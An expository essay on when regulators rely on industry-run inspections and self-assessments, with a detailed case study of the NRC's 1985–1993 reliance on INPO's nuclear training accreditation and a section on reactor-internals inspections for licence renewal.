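# When regulators rely on industry-run inspections and self-assessments, and on what conditions that reliance is renewed

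## What it means for a regulator to rely on an industry programme

Regulators license far more activity than they can inspect. Much of the evidence that a medicine, an aircraft or a power station is safe therefore comes from the company that makes or runs it, and the regulator has to decide how much to rely on that evidence. This question is long-standing in nuclear power, aviation, meat inspection and banking, but newer in artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable models also test them for dangerous behaviour.

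*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a drug factory run by the Australian subsidiary of an American company. The company's headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Assuming a five-day week, the company provided at least thirty inspector-days a year and the state provided one. A department that must decide whether such a factory keeps its licence has to use the company's evidence to know what happens there on the other days.

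Reliance means that a regulator uses the industry's checks, instead of its own, as grounds for a licensing or oversight decision. The checks may come from a single firm or from an industry-run programme, in which the regulated firms, or a body they fund, design and carry out inspection, accreditation or testing.

### Forms of reliance

Arrangements differ in how much checking the regulator still does. The regulator relies least on industry when it reads a firm's self-assessment (the firm's own evaluation of whether it or its product meets a requirement) and can still inspect for itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated fish processors this way around 2000. Each firm wrote a plan for controlling contamination and recorded how it followed the plan, and an FDA inspector read both on a yearly visit.

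A regulator that endorses an industry programme goes further by stating that following the programme is an acceptable way to meet a requirement. A firm that follows it no longer has to argue its own case from scratch.

A regulator can also let industry inspectors replace its own. In 1968, the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American brokers' body, inspected 45% of its members for breaches of federal securities rules. Braithwaite notes that in 1969 the government's own inspectors inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association.

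Delegation is the strongest form of reliance. The regulator formally grants its own powers to the regulated firm's employees, whose approval then counts as the regulator's. Boeing employees held such powers during the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Each stronger form of reliance leaves the regulator with one fewer chance to notice a mistake. A regulator that reads self-assessments can still send someone to the plant, but under delegation it is possible that nobody outside the firm ever checks the work.

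Braithwaite proposed a model he called enforced self-regulation, in which a firm keeps its own inspectors but is not free to ignore them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets it out at length. Each company writes its own safety rules, and the agency approves them or sends them back if they fall short of minimum standards set by the legislature. The company then sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group instead of inspecting the factory floor. Breaking the company's own rules becomes an offence. If managers overrule the inspection group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by failing to do so.

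Parts of this model already existed. American coal mines submitted their own plans for supporting the roof, and after a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for departing from an approved plan. But Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no scheme that combined public enforcement of private rules with compulsory private inspection, so the full model was an untested proposal.

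Management-based regulation is a broader idea than reliance on an industry programme. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator can prescribe the equipment a firm uses (acting) or limit the harm it may cause (output). Under management-based regulation, it instead intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures to control them. Usually the firm must also carry out those procedures. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for this approach strongest where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all, and where the government cannot readily measure the harm.

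### The case for relying on firms

Firms know their own plants. In the pharmaceutical industry, company inspectors specialised in their employer's products, while government inspectors had to be generalists. People also talked more freely to company inspectors. One American executive told Braithwaite that his staff had instructions to answer an FDA inspector's questions but volunteer nothing. Company inspectors could also use methods that the law denied to government inspectors. One quality manager suspected his laboratory of recording weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product in among its samples to see whether anyone would catch it.

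Regulators also have too few inspectors. Coglianese and Lazer counted more than 25,000 facilities covered by one American rule on chemical accidents and more than 15,000 covered by another. Even a much larger inspectorate could not have found every way each facility might fail.

Speed is another attraction. An agency writing one rule for a whole industry has to foresee every loophole and precedent, and the drafting can take years. Ayres and Braithwaite expected rules written firm by firm to change faster, and experience in the coal mines partly supported this. Officials approved most plans for roofs, dust and ventilation in a couple of person-days, although an unfamiliar design could take thirty.

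Much of this evidence comes from interviews with executives, and the comparison of inspections comes from one plant in a company that Braithwaite counted among the more reputable. The evidence shows that a firm can inspect itself well, but not how many do. Braithwaite wrote that corporations may be more capable than the government of regulating their own conduct, but that this does not make them more willing to do it.

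### The case for doubt

The best measurement of that unwillingness comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. In their experiment, 233 of the 473 plants received auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a common pool, while the other 240 carried on as before, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. Independent teams repeated a sample of the measurements (back-checks), and in the second year auditors under the new terms could earn a bonus for accuracy. Reporting improved and the plants polluted less. The experiment cannot separate the effect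 of the back-checks from that of the pay, because several things changed together. Still, these were outside auditors with professional reputations of their own, and it is hard to see why a plant's employees would report more accurately if nobody repeated their work.

A firm may also prefer not to look for hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its own process will uncover a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will go ahead if the cost is lower than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a hazard which the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm will not do the study if given the choice. A regulator that punishes firms for what they find, without requiring them to search, can therefore end up with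 less searching than if it had not intervened.

A firm may keep its findings to itself, and an insider can most easily leave out the hazards that only an insider would spot. The FDA faced a version of this problem in 1978, when it required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units. Companies argued that the units would write blander reports if the agency could read them, and the FDA agreed not to ask for their findings in routine inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest a compromise in which reports stay private unless managers refuse to act on them. They concede that no rule can fully guarantee the independence of a firm's inspectors, since a manager who may not dismiss them can still cut their travel or give them bad offices. They therefore insist that the state keep doing some inspections itself, even of large companies.

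This last condition concerns the regulator's own competence. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but most of them could judge only whether a plant carried out its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it would take up to five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for. The inspectors' old job had never required them to evaluate such plans. An agency that stops inspecting also risks losing the skills it already has, and with them any basis for telling a good industry report from a bad one.

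These concerns also apply to newer industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies "grading their own homework", and are also wary of an approach that depends entirely on governments having the technical expertise. On environmental protection, Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can bring improvements, but that the improvements are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on these strategies.

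### Reliance in two stages

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should never delegate to firms wholesale or without conditions. One way to attach conditions is two-stage reliance, in which the regulator first accepts an industry-run programme provisionally, then uses the early results to decide whether to continue the reliance, change it or end it. The early results are whatever evidence exists when the first stage closes: completed checks and their findings, comparisons with the regulator's own checks, and outcomes. A renewal condition is something that must happen, or that the industry must show, for the reliance to continue beyond a set date or event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a first stage in February 1985, when it accepted the industry's commitment to improve staff training and put off writing a rule (*NRC's experiment with plant personnel training*).

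For any arrangement of this kind, it matters what the regulator accepted at first, what evidence decided whether to renew it and who gathered that evidence, and what could have ended it. The regulator might first have accepted a promise, a written programme or a body of finished checks, which are very different things to trust. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that light oversight works because the firm believes heavier oversight will follow if it misbehaves. If they are right, a regulator that has disbanded its inspectors is in a weak position at renewal, whatever the renewal conditions are, because it has no inspectors to fall back on.

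### What early results can show

Process measures count completed checks and compliance with procedures, while outcome measures count harm, defects or failures. Early results are mostly process measures because these are available immediately. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they might use less. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, but this figure is self-reported and does not measure the quantity of chemicals. Poor process results also leave outcomes uncertain. Three years into the FDA's programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules, but this does not show how many people fell ill.

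If management-based regulation suits industries whose harms the government cannot readily measure, regulators will be most inclined to rely on industry programmes where outcome measures are weakest.

Where the harm is rare, the outcome measure at the end of the first stage may simply be zero. There is a standard way to work out what a zero is worth. Suppose a programme reports *n* checks and no failures. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each check, and assume that the checks are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances on the next. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability at 5%:

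(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when *n* trials have produced no failures. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula, for any *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event.

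For 60 clean checks the bound is 3/60, or 5% (the exact calculation gives 4.9%), so 60 inspections without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 20. For 1,000 clean checks the bound is 0.3%, or about one in 333. A programme would need about three million clean checks to exclude a failure rate above one in a million. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) make the point easier to picture by noting that after no events in *n* patients, three events in the next *n* would still be quite possible.

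The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, and in inspection records they often aren't. The 60 checks might cover six plants, ten at each, and whatever makes one check at a plant come out clean might make the other nine clean too. The record would then contain only six independent trials, and the exact bound would be 39%.

The sample must also resemble the cases that matter. On about half of the FDA's yearly visits to fish processors, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. The Australian drug factory knew when the government was coming, and no number of announced visits can establish a limit on the failure rate for the rest of the year.

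The checks also have to be real. A medical director told Braithwaite about a scientist whom he suspected of running 10 of 100 required safety trials and inventing the other 90. If all 100 results had been clean, an outside reader would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3%, but ten real trials support a bound of 26%. Honest checks can also miss failures. If an inspection catches only a fraction *d* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*), so when *d* is one half, 60 clean checks are consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%. A clean record can't be used to estimate *d*, so someone has to measure it separately, by repeating a sample of the checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by planting known defects, as the quality manager did with his understrength samples.

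## Training of nuclear plant staff in the United States, 1985 to 1993

In February 1985, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put off writing a training rule, gave the nuclear industry two years to show that its own training programme worked, and told NRC staff to check whether it did. This is the clearest documented case of two-stage reliance, because the staff's evaluation is public and includes the examination results.

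### Three Mile Island and the proposed rule

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Official inquiries concluded that operators there and across the industry had too little training to respond to an accident, according to *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. Many plant owners had no simulator (a working replica of the control room), so they sent their operators to practise on the reactor makers' simulators.

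In section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave the NRC twelve months from January 1983 to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. These had to establish "instructional requirements". Guidance, unlike a regulation, does not ordinarily bind a plant, so it was unclear whether guidance alone would satisfy Congress.

In February 1984, the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a staff history, the rule would not have prescribed education or experience. Each utility would have analysed what a job required and based its training on that analysis, a method the US military already used under the name "systems approach to training". The NRC would then have judged the resulting programmes. This was management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, because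 plants would still have decided what to teach.

The industry objected even to this. Eugene Wilkinson, the retiring president of the industry's safety body, warned that a rule would halt most of the body's work on accrediting training. An official of an industry committee on management and personnel said a rule would "destroy industry initiative", because plants would settle for satisfying the NRC when they might have aimed higher. Wilkinson asked the NRC to wait until the industry had drafted its own proposals. Industry representatives also argued that the law allowed the NRC to issue guidelines or a policy statement on training instead of a rule.

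### How accreditation worked

After Three Mile Island, utilities created a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to improve how they managed and ran their plants. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it. INPO accredited ten training programmes at each plant, including those for control room operators and their supervisors, maintenance workers, chemistry and radiation protection technicians, and engineers and managers.

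The plant's staff first compared each training programme with INPO's criteria and wrote a self-evaluation report. An INPO team then visited the plant. The team included permanent INPO evaluators and peer evaluators from other utilities, whose own plants would face the same kind of visit. It reported its findings, and the plant generally dealt with the recommendations before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decided on accreditation. In 1984 the board had two utility executives, a training specialist from outside the nuclear industry, an academic and a member recommended by the NRC. Accreditation normally lasted four years.

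The board accredited its first five programmes, all at Duke Power's Oconee plant, in August 1983. By June 1984 it had accredited 21 programmes at five plants. The NRC could therefore look at a working programme before deciding to rely on it, but most of what it accepted in 1985 had been promised and not yet done.

### What the NRC accepted in 1985

The commissioners approved the policy statement 5–0 on 7 February 1985. The commission's secretary, Chilk (1985), recorded the vote in *Staff Requirements*, and the transcript in NRC's *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (1985) confirms it and shows that the session lasted two minutes. One commissioner, James Asselstine, voted for the policy even though the majority had turned down changes he proposed. Lochbaum gives a different count, writing that the commissioners chose a policy statement over a rule by three votes to two.

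The split that Lochbaum reports seems to come from an earlier decision, in June 1984. The NRC history describes the two dissenters in that decision as the ones who wanted a policy statement, which would mean that the majority still favoured a rule. Lochbaum also quotes Commissioner Victor Gilinsky's complaint about the industry's "feeble approach toward shift experience requirements", which belonged to a related but separate dispute. An NRC record from spring 1984 shows that Gilinsky lost 4–1 when he proposed that every shift include someone who had already held a licence at a commercial reactor. He was no longer a commissioner in February 1985.

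In the policy statement that Chilk attached, the NRC endorsed INPO's programme and accepted accreditation as one way to provide proper training. It promised not to write new training rules for at least two years. The utilities promised their best efforts to have all ten programmes at each plant "ready for accreditation" by the end of 1986. A programme counted as ready once the plant had submitted its final self-evaluation to INPO. The industry's main commitment was therefore to finish its self-assessments, and it set no target for how well anyone would perform after training.

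The NRC would continue to examine operators and inspect training, observe some of INPO's visits, attend the board's meetings and monitor events that involved human error. Its staff also had to evaluate the results independently. But the NRC relaxed enforcement during the trial. It would generally not cite plants for training violations if they made reasonable efforts to carry out the programme and corrected the violations promptly. Wilful violations, slow corrections and failures to report could still lead to penalties. The number of citations therefore became a poor measure of how well the trial was going.

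The NRC could hold off "only as long as the industry programs produce the desired results". The commissioners did not define those results in the statement or say how much improvement they expected, so the trial began without any agreed standard for failure.

### The two-year evaluation

In May 1987 the NRC's executive director reported to the commissioners in *The 2-Year Evaluation on Implementation of the Commission Policy Statement on Training* (Stello, 1987). Stello said the industry had met its commitment to have ten programmes at each of 61 sites, 610 in all, ready for accreditation by the end of 1986. By April 1987 the board had accredited 369 programmes at 60 sites, and 17 plants had all ten accredited.

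INPO had made 114 team visits by then, ten of them to newer plants, and NRC staff had watched 19. The staff found the visits thorough and professional, although some observers worried that INPO might apply its criteria differently from one plant to the next. Senior NRC staff attended nearly all of the board's meetings and considered its reviews independent and of high quality. The board had deferred accreditation only twice, and it had accredited some programmes based on commitments to do more work later.

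The board had accredited 369 programmes and made two deferrals. It might have been lenient, or the plants might have fixed their problems before their cases came up. The NRC could not tell which by watching the meetings and needed to check programmes after accreditation. Its staff reviewed 20 training programmes at eight sites, about 5% of the number the board had approved. Eighteen of the 20 had used a systematic method to work out the tasks in each job, and 16 had learning objectives for every task. Only two had used the analysis to decide what continuing training people needed, and one programme taught by a contractor had no learning objectives. The staff concluded that all 20 were following most of the method, a finding about the training process rather than its results.

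The staff also reviewed the NRC's own reports on plants, where the results were worse. Examiners had written 165 reports on operator examinations over the two years, and 103 of these identified a generic weakness, meaning one that about a third of a plant's candidates shared. Almost half of the reports criticised candidates' knowledge or use of procedures, especially for emergencies and abnormal conditions. Weaknesses of this kind had led Congress to act, although Stello notes that plants had recently redesigned their emergency procedures, which may account for part of the problem.

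More than 40% of inspection reports described shortcomings in how plants taught emergency and abnormal procedures. A similar share described faults in the examinations that plants set for their own staff, such as questions that were too easy, reused papers and lowered pass marks. Violations were about as common at accredited plants as elsewhere.

Inspectors reported better lesson plans and more attention from managers at accredited plants, and the NRC described well-staffed training departments and new simulators in its periodic assessments of plant performance. The NRC's regional offices believed that training had improved since accreditation began, but none could show that accreditation had caused this. The offices also said that some plants had failed to carry out their accredited programmes, and that INPO had no timely way to confirm that plants kept their commitments. Stello told the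 commissioners in his covering paper that INPO tracked these commitments by computer and that the board reviewed them every month, but he did not reconcile this with the regional offices' account.

The staff had also hoped to use the incident reports that plants had to file with the NRC. But the forms had no code for training as a cause, so the staff could not tell which incidents had resulted from bad training and left the reports out of the evaluation. If a training code had been added in 1985, the NRC would have had an outcome measure by 1987.

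### The examination results

The closest substitute was the NRC's licensing examination, which every prospective reactor operator takes. It has a written part and an operating part, and in the 1980s the operating part combined an oral examination with a simulator test. NRC staff compared pass rates at accredited and non-accredited plants for the two American reactor designs, the boiling water reactor (BWR), which makes steam in the reactor vessel, and the pressurised water reactor (PWR), which makes it in a separate circuit.

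| Period | Design | Status | Plants | Written candidates | Passed | Operating candidates | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1985 | BWR | Accredited | 7 | 88 | 86% | 96 | 93% |
| Fiscal 1985 | BWR | Non-accredited | 21 | 357 | 77% | 351 | 86% |
| Fiscal 1985 | PWR | Accredited | 19 | 323 | 84% | 309 | 88% |
| Fiscal 1985 | PWR | Non-accredited | 29 | 349 | 90% | 324 | 95% |
| Fiscal 1986 to December 1986 | BWR | Accredited | 12 | 145 | 90% | 156 | 91% |
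| Fiscal 1986 to December 1986 | BWR | Non-accredited | 19 | 291 | 90% | 277 | 90% |
| Fiscal 1986 to December 1986 | PWR | Accredited | 24 | 382 | 84% | 341 | 88% |
| Fiscal 1986 to December 1986 | PWR | Non-accredited | 24 | 566 | 87% | 469 | 89% |

Operators who already hold a licence must requalify periodically, and the staff compared those results too.

| Fiscal year | Status | Written candidates | Passed | Oral candidates | Passed | Simulator candidates | Passed |
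|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Accredited | 48 | 71% | 18 | 100% | 18 | 89% |
| 1985 | Non-accredited | 242 | 77% | 121 | 97% | 28 | 90% |
| 1986 | Accredited | 139 | 78% | 128 | 97% | 53 | 96% |
| 1986 | Non-accredited | 96 | 72% | 53 | 94% | 52 | 90% |

Stello reports that none of the differences between accredited and non-accredited plants was statistically significant. He names no test. The claim is easy to check for the PWR written examination in 1985, where 84% of 323 candidates passed at accredited plants and 90% of 349 passed elsewhere. If accreditation made no difference, the best estimate of the common pass rate is

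(0.84 × 323 + 0.90 × 349) / (323 + 349) = 0.871

and the standard error of the gap between the two groups is

√[0.871 × 0.129 × (1/323 + 1/349)] = 0.026

The gap of 0.06 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, with the accredited plants doing worse. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 50, so the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. The percentages in the table are rounded, but any whole numbers of passes that fit them give a gap of at least 2.1 standard errors. The accredited plants also did worse on the operating test, by 3.2 standard errors. Among BWR candidates, the accredited plants did better, by nine points on the written test and seven on the operating test, but both gaps were just short of significance.

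The staff may have combined the results for the two reactor designs. The written pass rates for 1985 then become 84.4% at accredited plants and 83.4% at the others, and the gap on the operating test also shrinks to about a point. Or they may have allowed for candidates at the same plant having related results because they share instructors and lesson plans. With about 14 PWR candidates per plant, a correlation of only 0.05 between them would make the variance 1 + 13 × 0.05 = 1.65 times as large. The gap on the written test would then fall to 1.8 standard errors, while the gap on the operating test would still be about 2.5. A finding of no significant difference is therefore defensible under some analyses, but Stello needed to say which one he used.

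None of this shows that accreditation made operators worse. Most plants were partway through the process in 1985 and 1986, so many candidates in the non-accredited group came from plants that gained accreditation shortly afterwards. Some candidates at accredited plants had probably finished their training before accreditation. Stello makes both points, which explain why a real benefit might not show up. They do not explain why accredited PWR plants did worse, because mixing two groups normally shrinks the difference between them without reversing it. The plants that gained accreditation early may have differed from the rest in other ways, or the gap may be partly due to chance, since the staff made many comparisons.

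The examinations would also have missed a modest benefit. With groups the size of the 1985 PWR groups, a statistical test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about seven percentage points.

The staff planned to start recording whether each candidate had completed an accredited programme. By then, however, nearly every plant's operator training was accredited, and Stello conceded that the NRC might never be able to measure accreditation's effect through examinations. The best opportunity had come earlier, when INPO had to decide the order in which to visit 61 sites. If it had drawn lots among the plants that were ready, the NRC could have compared plants visited early with those visited late, much as Duflo and colleagues later compared factories in Gujarat.

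### Did the results justify continuing?

Stello recommended that the NRC continue to endorse the programme and defer a rule, and there were good reasons to agree. The industry had met its deadline, and inspectors could see that plants were spending money on instructors and simulators. The NRC still examined every operator, so it had kept its most direct check. The rule its staff had proposed in 1984 would have required plants to use much the same method, so it would not obviously have produced better training by 1987.

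The evidence did not show that accredited plants trained people better than other plants did. The examination results were inconclusive at best, and inspectors found the same weaknesses in both groups. Stello said such deficiencies were to be expected while the industry made a difficult change. He may have been right, but a regulator could say this about almost any disappointing result in the first two years. If the NRC counted good findings in the programme's favour and attributed bad ones to its newness, it is hard to see what would have led the agency to stop relying on it.

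Stello also asked the staff to work with INPO to "evaluate and quantify training effectiveness", which the trial was supposed to have done. The results justified extending the trial, ideally with a better measure and a new end date, but not concluding that the programme worked.

### The 1988 policy and the court

In November 1988, the NRC issued a revised policy statement that declared the programme effective in ensuring that staff had the qualifications their jobs required. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (1990), the NRC also expanded its monitoring, ended the leniency on enforcement and took account of minor changes in the accreditation programme.

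Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, had been arguing since 1986 that Congress required binding rules. Its first lawsuit failed because the court held that it was too late to challenge the 1985 policy and too early to challenge the NRC's response to the group's petition for a rule. The petition was still pending when the group sued. The 1988 statement gave the group another opportunity to sue, and it did so within 60 days.

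The NRC and the industry argued that the decision not to write a rule had been final in 1985, and that the NRC had changed only details in 1988. But the NRC had announced a two-year trial, and evaluating that trial could have had no bearing on a decision that was already final. Wald (1990), in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, described the 1985 decision as temporary, and the court held that the NRC had reopened the question when it reviewed the results and chose to continue. A decision to renew reliance could therefore be challenged in court even after the deadline for challenging the original decision had passed.

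Public Citizen also won on the main question. In April 1990 the court held that section 306 obliged the NRC to set mandatory requirements, and that a policy statement encouraging good training did not meet that obligation. The NRC had renewed its reliance on INPO's programme on the basis of results, but the court did not rule on whether the programme worked.

The industry appealed to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department supported the appeal but did not file its own, because the NRC expected to write regulations that would keep most of the policy's flexibility. In November 1990 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

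### The 1993 rule

The commissioners unanimously rejected the staff's first draft of April 1991 as "highly prescriptive" and asked for a rule that covered the same jobs as INPO's programme and drew on the industry's documents. The NRC published the final version in April 1993 as 10 CFR 50.120.

Under this rule each plant must use a systems approach to train nine categories of staff, from shift supervisors to chemistry technicians. In the official notice enclosed with *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), the NRC explained that it would accept continued accreditation, together with effective implementation, as showing compliance. A plant could also comply without accreditation, but the NRC would then inspect its programme directly. Control room operators stayed under separate licensing regulations (10 CFR Part 55). The NRC expected no change to accredited programmes and no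 extra cost for the plants that ran them.

The court had ordered mandatory requirements, and the NRC complied by making the industry's existing practice mandatory. From 1993, a plant could no longer abandon the method for most of its staff without breaking a training rule. INPO's programme still exists, so the rule did not destroy the initiative behind it, contrary to the industry's warning in 1984. This is only a partial test of that warning, because the NRC wrote the rule around a programme that was already well established.

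While the NRC was preparing the rule, its commissioners asked whether it should change how it inspected training. The staff decided that routine training inspections were unnecessary and that the NRC should continue to inspect only for cause. Under a procedure the NRC revised in 1995, staff look for signs of declining human performance in event reports, examination results and other inspections. They then decide whether poor training might be responsible and whether to send inspectors.

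Inspection for cause saves effort, but it catches bad training only when that training produces a visible problem. The 1987 evaluation found inadequate lessons and weak examinations at accredited plants because inspectors went to look at them. An agency that waits for performance to decline will learn about many of these faults later, and no longer collects the evidence it would need to repeat the evaluation.

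### Peer pressure and its critics

INPO could not fine a plant or shut it down. Its president, Zack Pate, told the NRC in the first year of the trial that utilities which missed their deadlines would be publicly identified and "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why this kind of pressure worked. He argued that after Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the utilities, so each company had reason to care how the worst plant performed. INPO helped them act on this by rating plants and letting chief executives see how they compared with one another, which made a poor rating embarrassing in front of peers whose opinion they valued. Rees also thought that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because a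 utility that ignored its peers could expect trouble from the regulator.

The training programme fits this account reasonably well. Within about a year of the policy statement, INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, and the whole industry met the 1986 deadline. But the utilities knew that the NRC might write a rule if they failed. Peer pressure and the threat of regulation were both present throughout the trial, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much either would have achieved alone.

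Peers can also enforce a deadline more easily than a standard of quality, because everyone can see whether a plant has submitted its report, but it takes an expert to judge whether the training is good. The regional offices' complaint that some plants did not carry out their accredited programmes suggests that peer pressure weakened once a plant was accredited.

Critics outside the industry objected to both the secrecy and the lack of binding rules. Public Citizen had to file a freedom-of-information request for the NRC's correspondence with INPO. According to the NRC history, NRC inspectors read INPO's accreditation reports at the plant. When the board places a programme on probation, the inspectors' monthly report covers any significant safety issues but omits the programme's accreditation status. People living near a plant may therefore not know that it is in trouble, even when its peers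 do. Rees's account explains why executives would respond when their peers know, but it gives outsiders no way to check that they have.

Lochbaum criticises how the NRC arrived at the rule but considers the outcome a success. He writes that training is considerably broader and better than before Three Mile Island and that this has helped prevent another such accident. Writing in 2016, he also cites six recent events that poor training had made worse. In one, the owner had stopped training workers for certain refuelling tasks, and years later untrained workers failed to reattach the reactor vessel head properly.

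### How the NRC uses accreditation today

The NRC still endorses INPO's programme. According to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the NRC prepared with INPO's help, the endorsement encourages industry initiative and reduces the NRC's own evaluation and inspection work. NRC staff attend the accrediting board's meetings and observe some of INPO's evaluations.

INPO accredits training to what it calls a standard of excellence, which is above the legal minimum, so a plant on probation is not automatically in breach of the rules. The NRC reviews the circumstances and decides whether safety is at risk. If it wants to inspect the training, it normally waits until the probation ends, according to the staff history. If the board withdraws accreditation, the plant must explain why, and the NRC inspects immediately if the training process has broken down or the problem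 is significant for safety.

Accreditation also helps people obtain operator licences. An applicant must normally give the NRC details of their training and experience. The plant can instead certify that the applicant has completed an approved programme that follows the systems approach and uses an acceptable simulator. Because the NRC recognises accredited programmes as following the systems approach, INPO's judgement of a programme can replace the NRC's review of an applicant's training record.

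The licensing examination is still a separate check, though a less independent one than it was in 1985. Since 1999 plants have been able to draft their own examinations, and most do. The NRC reviews the drafts, administers all the operating tests and decides who receives a licence. Lochbaum reports pass rates of 85% to 89% on the written examination over ten years. These rates cannot show whether training has improved since the 1980s, because the examinations and the people who write them have changed.

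The NRC reports no notable increase in training deficiencies or operator errors since 2022. The public has few ways to check this, because the NRC has added no new reports since 2011 to the website where it published data on human performance at each plant.

The NRC relies on accreditation most heavily for staff who do not need a licence, such as mechanics, electricians and chemistry technicians. These staff take no NRC examination, and the NRC inspects their training only when there are signs that it has failed. Those signs may be harder to notice since the NRC cut its inspections in 2026.

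## Inspection of ageing reactor parts as a basis for licence renewal

An American nuclear plant's first licence lasts up to 40 years. The owner can apply to extend it by up to 20 years, and later by up to 20 more, for a total of 80. Each time, the owner has to show the NRC that it will manage the effects of ageing on the plant's long-lived parts. Some of these parts are inside the reactor vessel and hard to inspect. When owners of pressurised water reactors began applying for renewal, the industry was still working out how to inspect them. The NRC renewed some of these licences on the owners' promise to follow the industry's programme when it was ready. In 1985, by contrast, the commissioners had been able to look at some accredited training before they relied on INPO.

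### What the owner has to show

Under the renewal rule (10 CFR Part 54), the owner lists the safety-related structures that have no moving parts and that the plant does not replace on a fixed schedule. The owner works out how each structure can degrade and explains how the plant will keep it able to do its job. The owner must also re-examine any calculation that assumed a limited operating life.

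The owner does not have to finish this work before the NRC renews the licence. The legal standard, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About License Renewal Inspection Procedure (IP) 71003*, is that the necessary actions "have been or will be taken", so an owner can offer a promise to do the work later.

A reactor's internals are the steel structures that hold the fuel in place, keep the control rods aligned and direct cooling water through the core. Neutrons from the fuel gradually make the steel less tough. Steel that is also under stress in hot water can crack, which is called irradiation-assisted stress corrosion cracking. Parts can also wear, loosen, swell or suffer fatigue. The cracking depends on how many neutrons the steel has absorbed, so a part can last for decades without trouble and then start to fail. A clean record from a plant's first 30 years is therefore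 weak evidence about the next 30.

### Renewal on a promise

Exelon made several commitments when it sought to renew the licence of Three Mile Island Unit 1. This is the reactor next to the one that melted in 1979. Exelon agreed to participate in "the industry programs for investigating and managing aging effects on reactor internals", apply the results, and send the NRC an inspection plan at least 24 months before the extra 20 years began. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of the renewal in October 2009, more than two years before the industry had an accepted inspection guideline.

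Exelon filed its plan in April 2012, four days before the deadline. The NRC approved it in December 2014, eight months after the extra period had started, according to the NRC's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2014). By then Exelon had addressed only six of the eight items the NRC required, and had given dates for the analyses that would settle the other two. It had also moved some of the first inspections from 2015 to 2017. The late approval probably did little harm, because the guideline gave plants two refuelling outages after the start of the extra period to do most first inspections. But the commitment set a deadline only for Exelon's filing, and did not require the reactor to shut down while the NRC reviewed the plan.

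A promise of this kind is enforceable only if the licence refers to it, as Exelon's licence did. Other promises go into a tracking system that follows industry guidance the NRC has endorsed, and an owner can change some of them without the NRC's approval.

Before the extra operating period starts, the NRC sends a team to check that the owner has kept its promises. In 2008 it estimated that this would take about 28 inspector-weeks per reactor. For recurring inspections, the team checks that the plant has written and approved its procedures, scheduled the work and recorded it as a renewal commitment. The NRC calls such a programme "ready, but not completed". The team checks only process at this stage because many of the inspections are still years away.

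The industry also asked what the NRC would do if an owner had failed to keep most of its commitments as its original licence ran out. The NRC said its response could range from a meeting with managers to an order, depending on the case. One owner had already warned that it could not keep a commitment on time because the work depended on an industry method that the NRC had not yet approved.

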